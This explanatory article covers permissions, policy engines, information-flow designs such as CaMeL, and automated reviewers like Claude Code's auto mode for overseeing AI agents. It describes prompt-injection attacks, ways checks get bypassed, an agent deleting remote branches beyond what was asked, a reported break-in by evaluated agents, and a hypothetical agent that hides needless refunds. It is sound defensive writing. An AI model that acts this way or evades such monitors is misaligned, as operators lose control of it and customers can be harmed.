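# Trust but verify for autonomous AI agents: setting permissions and auditing what agents do

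## What it means to trust an agent and then check it

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages or changing records, while a plain chatbot only returns text. To "trust but verify" an agent means letting it act within set limits without asking a person each time, and using some mix of ordinary software, other AI models and people to check what it does. Most of the methods come from computer security and auditing, and the slogan comes from nuclear arms control.

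### The loop, and why nobody can approve every turn of it

An agent is built around a language model, which by itself can only produce text. Software around the model turns some of that text into action. The model receives a task and a description of its tools, then writes a tool call, which is a request to use one tool with particular inputs. The software runs the call or refuses it, and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This loop repeats until the model ends the task.

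In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the results of tool calls include file contents, web pages and command output, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. TechInformed, reporting on guidance from five countries' cyber-security agencies, also lists memory and planning as parts of an agent system, and notes that some agents create sub-agents to do parts of the work. The tool call is the natural place for a check, because nothing outside the model changes until the software runs the call.

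Later sections will return to this invented example. An online shop runs a customer-service agent with tools to read orders, issue refunds and send emails. In a month it takes 10,000 actions, of which 6,000 are order reads, 1,000 are refunds and 3,000 are emails. When a customer writes that a $40 lamp arrived broken, the agent reads the order, refunds the $40 and emails the customer to say so.

If an employee had to approve each action, at 30 seconds apiece, approvals would take 83 hours a month, roughly half a full-time job. Fifty of those hours would be spent letting the agent look at orders. The problem is worse for tasks that last hours, because the agent waits until somebody answers. Work stops when the person goes to lunch, and someone who stays at the screen to answer saves little time by handing the task over.

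By default, Claude Code asks the user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of these prompts and that over time they stop looking closely at what they approve, a decline known as approval fatigue. The 93% alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most of what a working agent does is harmless and an attentive reviewer would also allow most of it.

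Officials who run these systems disagree about how much human involvement is practical. At a Washington conference on 21 October 2026, reported by MeriTalk (2026), Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection said that a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies could keep a person at every step, given cutbacks and thin contract support. He preferred tools that do the work and report back, under restricted privileges and continuous monitoring. Their positions may be closer than they sound, because a person "in the loop" might approve each action or might only watch the agent and be able to stop it. The arithmetic above is a problem only for approving each action.

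### What verification meant in 1987

"Trust, but verify" is a Russian proverb. President Ronald Reagan quoted it on 8 December 1987, when he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In the Reagan Library's transcript, *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), Gorbachev replied, "You repeat that at every meeting." Reagan said that he liked it, then turned to the inspections.

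The treaty left little to trust. It required each side to eliminate all its ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres within three years, and banned both sides from producing or flight-testing such missiles again (Reagan Library, 1987). Each side also had to declare its missiles, launchers and sites as of 1 November 1987, update the list every six months, and report each movement of a missile within 48 hours of its completion.

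Inspectors then compared the declarations with what they found at the sites. After an initial round at the declared sites, each side could make 20 inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Inspectors also kept a permanent watch on the gates of one missile plant in each country. Neither side could interfere with the other's satellites and similar sensors, which diplomats call "national technical means".

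The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) lists 851 inspections by the United States and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successor states over thirteen years. It also lists 133 declared sites in the Soviet Union and 31 in the United States. Twenty short-notice visits a year could therefore reach at most about 15% of the original Soviet sites. These spot checks could work because inspectors had limits and declared data to compare their counts against. An inspector with no declared figure can report that a base holds twelve missiles, but cannot say whether twelve is a violation. Someone who reviews an agent's refunds likewise needs a written limit and a record of what the agent did.

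According to a White House statement from December 1988, Reagan had insisted from the start of the talks that having no treaty was better than having one the parties could not effectively verify (Reagan Library, 1988). The same rule would be demanding for agents, because it would exclude any permission whose use nobody can check.

The comparison is limited because the Soviet Union, as a party to the treaty, had to consent to every inspection, whereas a shop needs no consent from its agent and can have software examine every tool call. The treaty also shows that a permission or promise can outlast its checks, since the ban on missiles had no end date but the on-site inspections stopped on 31 May 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) records that the United States announced in 2018 that it would withdraw,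 citing Russian noncompliance, and that the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019. This does not prove that continuing the inspections would have saved the treaty.

### "Never trust, always verify"

Kindervag (2010), in *No More Chewy Centers*, a report for the research firm Forrester, complained that computer security staff trust a great deal and verify very little. He called "trust but verify" literally a joke, since both leaders laughed at it. He read the treaty as resting on verification alone, and changed the slogan to "verify and never trust". The version that caught on, "Never trust, always verify", appears in Forrester's *A Look Back At Zero Trust*, and the approach is called zero trust.

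Even Kindervag's founding document of zero trust includes a case in which a check after the fact caught the thief. A help-desk worker at a software supplier to the American credit bureaus sold access to people's credit reports, and the thefts continued for two years after he had left the job. In effect, he had a permission that nobody reviewed. The bureaus never noticed, but a customer, Ford's credit company, uncovered the scheme after going through its bills and receiving complaints from consumers.

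*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020; US National Institute of Standards and Technology, SP 800-207) turned the idea into a set of tenets. It defines zero trust as a way to reduce uncertainty when a system decides whether to grant each access request, assuming that an attacker is already inside the network. It uses an airport as an example, where passengers clear security once and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each gate, which shrinks the area of assumed trust. Access to one resource does not automatically give access to another, and each grant should carry the least privilege that the task needs.

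The disagreement over the two slogans is partly about wording. Kindervag attacked trust without verification, which Reagan did not propose. Zero trust also allows for a good record, since Rose and colleagues list previously observed behaviour among the things an access policy may take into account. The two slogans become nearly the same when security writers apply zero trust to agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), a blog post about an open specification, starts from "never trust, always verify" and then says that an agent must earn trust through its behaviour. At its third level of autonomy, which most people would call trust but verify, an agent acts first and notifies people afterwards, for example when automating refunds within limits.

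Zero trust denies every request by default until a check has passed, even if the request comes from inside the company's network, whereas trust but verify lets an agent act within its limits and leaves some of the checking until later.

The slogans also apply to different questions. An access check determines whether the agent may use the refund tool and up to what amount, but not whether a particular customer deserved a refund. Rose and colleagues concede the general point with the example of an attacker who has a real human-resources employee's credentials and computer, and who may still be able to open the employee database. Zero trust limits what an agent can reach, but the operator must still place some trust in the agent within those limits. An operator can therefore use both rules, making strict access decisions at the boundary and later reviewing the work done within it.

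### Before, during and after

A check can happen before an action, during the task, or after the work is done, and its timing determines what it can still prevent.

A check made before the action is either a permission or an approval. A permission is a standing right that software outside the model enforces, such as "refunds up to $100". An approval is a decision on one tool call, made by a person or by an automated reviewer, which is a separate model that takes the person's place. Both can prevent the harm entirely, because a blocked action never runs. But they usually check one step at a time, so ten refunds of $90 to the same customer would each pass a $100 limit.

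Monitoring during the task can catch that pattern, because a monitor can look at the sequence. It cannot undo refunds already issued, but it can stop the eleventh, suspend the agent or withdraw its credentials, so most of its value lies in its speed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI*, an opinion article, describes an evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute in which monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff contained the incident within an hour. The article also describes a case in which an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June. The agency concerned, Services Australia, heard of it twelve weeks later, on 10 September, when there was little left to contain.

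After an agent acts, people can spot-check a sample of its completed actions or audit a record of what it did and under what authority. The consultancy Cognizant's *Systems of trust* (2026) points out that a record of an unauthorized transfer helps an organization investigate but does not prevent that transfer. A later check can still prevent the next one, by showing that a limit is too loose or that an agent should lose a permission, and sometimes it can reverse the original. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model approves actions in place of the user, but Anthropic lets edits to files inside the user's project through without a reviewer because people can inspect them later using version control, which keeps earlier copies.

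How much checking can wait therefore depends largely on which actions people can undo. The shop can correct a wrong note on an order later, and it can perhaps recover a mistaken refund. But it can't take back an email that discloses one customer's address to another, so a check can help those two customers only if it happens before the email is sent.

### Four reasons an agent may do harm

Anthropic sorts the causes of dangerous agent actions into four categories. The first is overeagerness, in which the agent tries to help the user but goes beyond what the user authorized, for instance by using a password it found. The second is honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges what its action will affect, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. The third is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the agent reads redirect it to someone else's purpose.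 The fourth is misalignment, in which the agent pursues a goal of its own.

At the shop, an overeager agent might refund a whole order because a customer complained about slow delivery. An agent that makes an honest mistake might refund the wrong one of two similar orders. A customer's message could contain an injected instruction disguised as a note from the manager. The fourth case is harder to picture at a refund desk, but an agent whose training rewarded it for closing complaints might issue refunds just to close them, and word its notes to avoid questions about the refunds.

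It isn't always clear whether an agent was overeager or made a mistake. Anthropic's incident log includes a case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote copies of code branches. Anthropic counts this as overeager behavior, but it could as easily be called a mistake. A workable test is to ask whether the agent was wrong about the facts or about the extent of its authority.

Evidence for the four is uneven. Anthropic had examples of overeager actions and honest mistakes from internal testing, and tuned its automated reviewer to them. On injection, Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that an attacker might trick a software agent into doing a task that the attacker had no right to perform. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see models pursuing goals of their own in practice, but it wrote this before July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems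 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whether that incident belongs under the fourth heading has to be judged from the incident reports.

As Anthropic notes, the cause of an action makes no difference to the outcome if a check stops the action. The cause matters a good deal, though, when a check only samples actions. A random sample will catch some honest mistakes, because an agent makes them whether or not anyone is looking. But an attacker who writes prompt injections can study the check and adapt, and an agent with its own goal might behave well exactly where it expects review.

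### Counting a check's errors

Any check can miss harmful actions or flag harmless ones. Rose and colleagues describe both errors in automated security tools, which can mistake attacks for normal activity and innocuous actions for attacks. Suppose that 100 of the refund agent's 10,000 monthly actions are harmful, a share chosen only for easy arithmetic, and that an automated reviewer examines all 10,000.

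| | Reviewer stops it | Reviewer lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful actions that the check lets through, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The catch rate, or recall, is the share of harmful actions that the check stops or flags, here 80%. The miss rate and the catch rate always add up to 100%. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of *harmless* actions that the check stops or flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%.

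Each rate has its own denominator, and mixing them up leads to bad conclusions. A false-alarm rate of 1% means that the reviewer stopped 1% of the harmless actions. The share of its alarms that were false is much higher, at 55%, because 99 of the 179 actions it stopped were harmless. Overall accuracy can also mislead. This reviewer is correct on 98.8% of all actions, while one that approved everything without looking would be correct on 99%, despite a miss rate of 100%.

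Lowering a check's miss rate usually raises its false-alarm rate. A stricter reviewer catches more of the harmful refunds but also holds up more of the proper ones, so it is hard to judge a check by its miss rate alone.

The table also shows the 20 misses, a number the shop would not have. Staff can look through the 179 stopped actions and sort the real problems from the false alarms, but the misses are among the 9,821 actions that the reviewer passed, about one in 490. Staff will discover some of them only if a customer complains or somebody goes back and checks.

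## Setting the bounds: permissions enforced outside the model

Permissions limit the damage from actions that an automated reviewer misses. If the payment software rejects every refund above $100, the agent cannot issue a $5,000 refund, whatever its intent, even if the reviewer misses the attempt. Most of the theory behind such limits dates from the 1970s and 1980s, when organisations began sharing one computer among many users who had no reason to trust each other.

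### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should work with only the rights the job requires. The paper treats reading a file and writing to it as separate permissions, so an operator can grant one without the other. The refund agent needs to read orders but never needs to change a price. To handle the broken lamp, it needs to read only one of the thousands of orders on file.

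They also advised refusing access by default, which later became part of zero trust. With that default, if the shop forgets to write a rule, the agent gets stuck and somebody notices. A rule forgotten when the shop allows everything it has not forbidden leaves a gap that nobody may ever notice.

Agents make both principles harder to apply. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) point out that anyone can read an ordinary program's code and list what it may attempt, whereas an agent chooses its actions as it works. Their system refuses any undefined type of action and records the attempt so that an operator can decide whether to define it. The table of these records has only one row for each type of action, because an agent, unlike a person, may retry a refused action repeatedly and would otherwise fill the table.

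Many operators apply least privilege through ordinary user accounts. Aaron Beardslee of the security company Securonix, quoted in IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, recommends limiting an agent through the roles of the account it runs under. The agent should have its own account, though. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that when an agent uses an employee's login, every later record attributes its actions to the employee.

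### The reference monitor

A limit is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) considered this problem for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. Until then, the Air Force had mostly protected its systems by keeping outsiders away and clearing every user for the most secret file on the system. Sharing a machine added the threat of a malicious user who had a valid account and could write programs. The operator of an AI agent is in a similar position, because the agent already has valid access and decides for itself what to try.

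Anderson proposed a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what is authorized. He pictured the list as a grid with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. The refund agent's row would have "read" under orders, "refund up to $100" under payments and nothing under prices.

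The monitor must run on every attempt, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson described a commercial Honeywell system that failed these requirements. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when working on a user's behalf. The operating system itself couldn't serve as the monitor either, because nobody could fully test its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

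Permission checks on an agent must cover every route to the same result. A $100 limit inside the refund tool does little good if the agent can also run a command that contacts the payment service directly.

Coding agents may be able to tamper with their own settings, because those settings are files and the agents edit files. According to Anthropic's documentation, the settings files inside a Claude Code project cannot start a session in auto mode or in the mode that skips most approval prompts, even though auto mode is the default for most interactive sessions in current versions. For a related reason, Oswal and Cadeddu object to checks that run inside the agent's own process, where the same team changes both the agent and its checks under the same deadlines.

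The size requirement rules out a language model as the reference monitor, since nobody can test one completely. An automated reviewer can still be a useful second check. A policy engine, a separate program that evaluates written rules, comes much closer to Anderson's standard. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) notes that Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, lets software check the logic of a set of rules, and that its developers have mathematically proved some properties of the engine. Such proofs matter because a failed attack doesn't show that a system is secure, as Anderson observed of teams hired to break into systems.

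### The confused deputy

Even a perfect monitor can approve the wrong action if it cannot determine whom a program is acting for. Hardy gave the standard example in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes events about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler, which turns programmers' code into runnable programs, had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

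The compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to specify which one it was using. Checking for the billing file's name would not have fixed the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and more would be added later.

The refund agent is in the same position. It has the shop's authority over every order, and it reads messages from customers who don't. If a customer asks about someone else's order, the agent may look it up with the shop's authority and send the answer. An access list would not help, because the agent is on the list for all orders. The agent is also easier to confuse than the compiler was, because a model reads its operator's instructions and a customer's message as one stretch of text, while the compiler received the file name as a separate item.

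Hardy's solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. The compiler would hold a ticket for its statistics file, and the user would give it another for the output file. A user without a ticket for the billing file could not give the compiler one. At the shop, the website could give the agent a ticket for the logged-in customer's orders, so naming someone else's order would not give the agent access to it. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from the security company Semgrep, recommends capabilities for agents for this reason.

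### One refund, step by step

A customer has reported the broken $40 lamp, and the model writes a tool call to refund $40 on order 5512. The shop's software must first identify the program that sent the call. In Oswal and Cadeddu's design, the computing platform identifies it from facts the agent cannot choose, such as where it runs and under which service account. A name in the request would not be proof of identity, because the agent could write any name there.

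The agent also needs a credential, which is data that proves to other software who the agent is or what it may do. The credentials Oswal and Cadeddu describe identify the agent and expire within minutes. The shop can also issue a credential that is valid only for this task, a refund on order 5512. If the agent then follows an injected instruction to act on order 5513, the credential will not work.

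Next, the policy engine compares the call with the shop's rules. In Cedar, one allow rule and one deny rule might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"issueRefund",
  resource
) when { context.amount_usd <= 100 };

forbid (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"issueRefund",
  resource
) when { context.refunds_to_customer_30d >= 3 };
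```

The principal is whoever makes the request, the resource is the order, and the context holds facts about this call. Cedar denies any request that no "permit" rule covers, and a "forbid" rule that applies overrides any "permit". The lamp refund passes if the customer has had fewer than three refunds in the past 30 days. A $400 refund fails because no rule permits it.

The second rule also stops the customer who tries to collect ten refunds of $90 each, by blocking the fourth. This works only because the shop's own software counts the refunds and supplies the total. If the agent supplied the total, the rule would be only as reliable as the agent's report.

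An approved call runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, networks and programs it can reach. According to Anthropic's documentation, permission modes determine whether Claude Code asks before an action, and the sandbox determines what the action can reach once it runs. The refund tool, for example, might be able to contact only the payment provider. Beardslee told IT Brew that he restricts his agents to specific ports on a specific target. In the same article, Meghan Hollis of the research firm Gartner said that organisations can build a sandbox from ordinary firewall rules and network segmentation, provided that they check for gaps. Sandboxes had such gaps in several incidents in 2026.

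The payment software issues the refund only after the request meets the rules, then returns the result to the model. The model wrote the request, but it never had the password to the payment account and had no part in applying those rules.

Oswal and Cadeddu report that these checks make each action wait for a network round trip and a policy decision, and that every agent needs a helper program to manage its credentials. If the policy engine goes down, every agent that depends on it stops, because the safe response is to refuse. They concede that simpler checks inside the agent's own software are enough when its actions are few and fixed, it deals with no outside parties, and nobody will ever need proof of what it did. The refund agent has only three tools, but it deals with customers who may dispute a refund.

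### Why a written instruction is not a permission

Many rules for agents are written instructions to the model, such as "never refund more than $100". These instructions affect behaviour. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) cites a finding that removing one sentence about an agent's scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%. But they depend on the model, which may misread them or follow an injected instruction instead. A refund limit in the payment software holds regardless of what the model has read.

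Yan measured how many written rules could become enforced permissions. Claude Code reads plain-language instructions from developers in a file called CLAUDE.md. It also has built-in controls, including deny rules, which according to Anthropic block an action in every permission mode. Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files through GitHub's code search in August 2026 and extracted 4,661 lines and sentences containing words such as "must", "never" and "do not". A language model classified 870 of them as security rules and found a built-in control for 144 of those, or 16.6%.

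Yan considers that figure too high. Two security practitioners independently labelled 180 of the candidates without seeing the model's answers, then settled their disagreements. By their labels, only 35% of the model's matches were correct. The model tended to count a rule as a match if a deny rule could block the command, ignoring the condition attached to it. One such rule was "run npm publish only when cutting a release", where npm publish puts a software package online. A deny rule would block every release, and no built-in control can detect whether a release is under way.

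The model had also missed about a third of the real security rules, so its total of 870 was too small. Correcting for both errors leaves about 50 real matches among roughly 1,160 rules, which agrees with Yan's main estimate of 4.4% (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%). The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a match, since one practitioner using a looser standard got 14.3%.

A deny rule can easily enforce an instruction that names an exact command, such as "do not run rails credentials". But no built-in control can enforce "never commit secrets or tokens", because the controls match commands and file paths, not the contents of files.

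The study does not show that 95% of these rules go unenforced, because Yan did not count checks that teams may have written themselves. The files came from search results ranked by relevance, and more than half of the repositories had no stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, so the results may not hold for large companies. On the other hand, a control that exists may not be switched on, or may do less than its name suggests. Yan found that a list of allowed domains in Claude Code's network sandbox blocks nothing unless the developer or an administrator also turns on a stricter setting.

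### When two permitted actions add up to a leak

The refund agent is allowed to read customer records and send email. Suppose a customer's message hides an instruction to look up another customer's address and include it in the reply. The agent follows the instruction, the policy engine approves both the lookup and the email because each is permitted, and the address leaks. This is the composition problem, in which individually acceptable permissions together allow an unacceptable result. A sandbox does not prevent the leak, because it lets the agent send email.

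Tighter permissions can reduce the problem. The ticket for one customer's orders would prevent this particular leak, and a rule could restrict email to the customer who wrote in. But some agents need both broad access and a way to send messages. For example, an agent may need to compare a customer's complaint with similar ones from other customers. Its email could then go to the right person but contain someone else's information. To catch that, the check needs a record of where each part of the email came from.

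Anderson's grid has no place for this information because it records who may read an order but not what happens to the contents afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder called the missing property confinement, meaning that a program can use data but cannot release it. They also described an early system, ADEPT, that labelled each new file with the highest secrecy level of the data that went into it. Information-flow control generalises this idea by attaching labels to data, keeping them attached as programs copy and combine it, and checking them before any data leaves. Rajani, Garg and Rezk connected this field to Hardy's problem in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They related a formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input can influence what a trusted program does.

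### CaMeL: plan first, read later

The best-known information-flow design for agents is CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025). An ordinary agent decides each step after reading the result of the last one, so anyone who can put text into that result can influence what the agent does next. CaMeL instead has one model write the plan before any untrusted text arrives.

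The planning model sees only the trusted request and writes a short program. At the shop, the request might be to handle a complaint and refund the item if it arrived broken. Without seeing the customer's message, the model would write a program to fetch it, look up the order, check whether the customer reports damage, and if so issue the refund and send a standard email.

A model has to read the message, so CaMeL uses a second, quarantined one that has no tools. The program sends it a narrow question, here whether the lamp is damaged, and expects an answer in a fixed form, here yes or no. A hidden instruction in the message might get the quarantined model to answer yes when the lamp is intact, but it cannot make the program look up another customer, because the program has no step that does so.

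A separate piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program line by line. It labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and passes the labels on to anything computed from that value. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a policy. Suppose the program is allowed to read Mr Okafor's address and to email Ms Silva. If it tries to email her a text containing the address, the policy can block the call because she is not one of the address's permitted readers.

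The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks such as email, banking and travel booking, with injected attacks. In the current version of the paper, CaMeL completes 77% of the tasks with what the researchers call provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The first version reported 67% for CaMeL. In the current results, the defence reduces task completion by 7 percentage points, a loss of about one in twelve of the tasks the undefended agent could do.

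Some of that loss is inherent in the design, because nobody can plan for a reasonable request like "Do what this email asks" without reading the email. Writing the policies also takes work, and when a policy blocks a step, the system may have to ask the user, which brings back approval prompts and the fatigue they cause.

"Provable" means that the protection follows from how the interpreter works, not from a catch rate measured on known attacks. The protection covers only the flows that the policies describe. It does not make the quarantined model's answers true, so a customer who lies about a lamp still gets the refund.

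### Authority for one action at a time

Other designs from 2026 address standing rights, which are permissions an agent holds whether or not its current task needs them. Oswal and Cadeddu's system keeps a standing policy but decides on each action separately. It also checks an off switch at every decision, so an operator can stop an agent without waiting for its credential to expire.

He and Yu go further and have the agent start with no authority to act. It submits a proposal, and the system builds what they call a justification proof. This is a structured record, not a proof in the mathematical sense. It contains the proposed change, the relevant facts, the policies that apply, an assessment of risk and a boundary *B*, which sets the most that an approval could permit:

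*B* = (action, resource, time window, obligations)

Several evaluators then examine the same record. The prototype has seven, including policy checkers, checkers of the system's current state, a simulator and a route to a human. A low-risk change needs three approvals from at least two kinds of evaluator, and a high-risk change needs four from at least three kinds. Enough rejections stop the change, as does one rejection from an evaluator with a veto. If neither approvals nor rejections reach their threshold, the system escalates the decision.

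After approval, the system issues a temporary credential whose scope must fit inside *B*. A credential for shutting down a server allows one action on one server within five minutes, with a last check that the server is no longer handling traffic.

He and Yu built this in about 4,500 lines of code and tested it on 10,000 synthetic requests, of which 2,400 were unsafe. Their system blocked or escalated all 2,400. A simpler system that checked policy first but then used standing credentials let 336 (14%) of them through. Standing credentials left an average of 450 resources open to change, compared with one under the new method. The average delay was 58 milliseconds, which would add about a minute in total across the shop's 1,000 monthly refunds.

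The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because He and Yu wrote the unsafe requests themselves to involve kinds of failure the system was built to catch. They say the result shows that the mechanism works as designed, not that its policies would be right in the real world. Their metrics also omit a false-alarm rate, so the test does not show how many of the 7,600 proper requests the system held up. The test's comparisons are more informative. When He and Yu removed only the temporary credentials, all 300 attempts to go beyond an approval after it was granted became executable.

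Unlike CaMeL, neither design labels data and tracks it from one action to the next. So an email with the wrong customer's address could still pass as properly approved, unless an evaluator happened to recognise the address.

All three systems exist as working software, but only CaMeL has results on a benchmark that others can run. Oswal and Cadeddu's system is in a few private pilots, and they report no measured outcomes. Parts of it are not yet connected, including a scanner for unregistered agents and a check for tampering with an agent's components. Records that span several organisations remain future work for He and Yu.

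Even installed checks can fail to run. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that one of their own components, meant to verify records, verified none for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. Its status was based on the absence of errors, and it found no errors because it wasn't checking any records. The shop could guard against the same failure in its policy engine by regularly sending a $400 refund request from a test account and confirming that the engine refuses it.

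## How automated reviewers replace approval prompts

Some requests need a judgement that fixed rules cannot make. The shop's policy engine refuses every $400 refund, even when a customer has returned a $400 sofa. With an automated reviewer, a second AI model makes these decisions, so the agent does not have to wait for a person.

Two coding agents brought this design into wide use in 2026. Anthropic launched auto mode for Claude Code in March (Help Net Security, *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*, 2026) and made it the default for most subscribers in August. OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex, in April.

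Both companies wanted to stop users from turning off the checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how frustrated Codex users switched to a full-access mode with no sandbox or wrote very broad standing permissions. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command that began with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program it can write. One settings file permanently approved a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks off.

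### Which actions auto mode reviews

Auto mode sorts tool calls into three tiers before they run. Anthropic lets calls in the first tier run immediately. This tier covers tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read files or search text, and commands the user has already allowed. Claude Code suspends very broad permissions, such as one for all Python commands, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the reviewer.

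Edits to files inside the user's project make up the second tier, and they also run without review. Anthropic now makes an exception for files that control the project's version history or Claude Code itself.

Everything else goes to the reviewer, including most commands, requests to websites, edits outside the project and the creation of sub-agents. If the shop used the same tiers, its 6,000 monthly order reads would skip review, and the reviewer would examine the 1,000 refunds and 3,000 emails.

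A separate program, which Anthropic calls a probe, looks for prompt injections in the web pages, files and command output that the agent reads. If it finds text that looks like one, it adds a warning to treat the text with suspicion and keep to the user's request. The probe does not remove the text, so the agent may still follow it. For the attack to succeed, the reviewer would then also have to approve a harmful tool call.

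### A fast answer, then a reasoned one

The reviewer is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and now Claude Sonnet 5 by default. Its instructions consist of a fixed template and three parts users can edit: a description of what to trust, a list of actions to block and a list of exceptions. The default block list had more than twenty rules at launch. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, running code from unknown sources and bypassing review on shared systems.

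Under the template, the reviewer must judge an action by its effect, not by how the command looks. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the reviewer has to evaluate the program. The standard for permission is also strict. A question such as "Can we fix this?" does not authorize the agent to start fixing.

Each review begins with a yes-or-no answer, and the model has instructions to block if in doubt. An action that passes runs at once, so most actions skip the longer review. If the answer is to block, the model considers the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding. This second stage takes less computation than a fresh review, because only the last instruction differs and the model can reuse most of its earlier processing.

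The first stage stops many harmless actions. The second releases most of them, along with a few dangerous ones. A harmful action gets through if either stage allows it, so adding the second stage can't lower the miss rate. Anthropic accepted some extra misses in exchange for far fewer false alarms.

### "Clean up old branches"

Programmers often work on branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. They usually have copies of some branches on their own computers and share others with their team on a remote server. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent set out to delete branches from the server.

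In auto mode, the agent can start by listing the remote branches. Current versions allow this without review because listing changes nothing. The probe scans the list before the agent reads it and adds a warning only if someone has hidden an instruction there.

Next, the agent selects the branches whose names fit a pattern and writes a command to delete them. The command neither reads a file nor edits one in the project, so it normally goes to the reviewer. But Git, the version-control program, deletes remote branches with a form of its "push" command, which programmers mostly use to upload work. If the user had already allowed all push commands, the deletion would run without review. Anthropic warns that even narrow permissions can let a destructive command through, and offers a setting that suspends all earlier permissions for shell commands while auto mode is on.

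If there is no such permission, the reviewer's first stage receives the user's request and the deletion command, and should block the command. The second stage then checks the block rules, the exceptions and the user's intent, in that order. Deleting the branches is destructive and irreversible, and no exception covers it. The user mentioned branches, but may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic gives this as an example of an action auto mode would block.

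Claude Code tells the agent why it blocked the action, and tells it to find a safer way and not to work around the block. The agent could delete only the local copies, or show the user the list of branches and ask. If the user answers "you can delete branches", the block should stay in place, because the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "Delete login-test and old-menu from the server" should be enough to lift the block, but only for those two branches.

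The hard part for an automated reviewer is judging whether the user has consented to an action. In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the reviewer failed to block a dangerous action, it had recognized the danger but treated a loosely related remark from the user as permission.

### What the reviewer may read

The reviewer in this example never receives the list of branches, because Anthropic removes the results of tool calls from the reviewer's input. Anthropic also removes everything the agent writes except its tool calls, so at launch the input contained only the user's messages and those calls.

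Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the reviewer has to judge the action itself. Otherwise, the agent could justify a bad action, for example by writing that a deletion is safe because the user had implicitly approved it, and the reviewer might accept the claim.

Prompt injections usually arrive in tool results. Suppose a file contains a hidden instruction to send the user's passwords to a website, and the agent tries to follow it. The reviewer has not read the file, so the instruction cannot influence it directly. The reviewer can still block the call, because sending passwords to an outside site is dangerous and the user never asked for it. CaMeL protects its planning model in a similar way, whereas auto mode protects only the reviewer and lets the working agent read everything.

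The reviewer did worse on a set of overeager actions when Anthropic also gave it the agent's prose and the tool results. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and limits how much the agent's own account can influence the decision. When the reviewer received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The drawback is that the reviewer often cannot check facts. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that number, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. If the agent deletes old branches, the reviewer cannot confirm that they are old or that they belong to the user. It may therefore block a deletion that anyone with the list of branches would recognize as harmless.

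Anthropic has since restored some of this information. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the reviewer. The reviewer also now reads CLAUDE.md, the file of plain-language instructions that Yan studied, so a rule such as "never force push" reaches both the agent and its reviewer. (A force push overwrites the shared history of a branch.)

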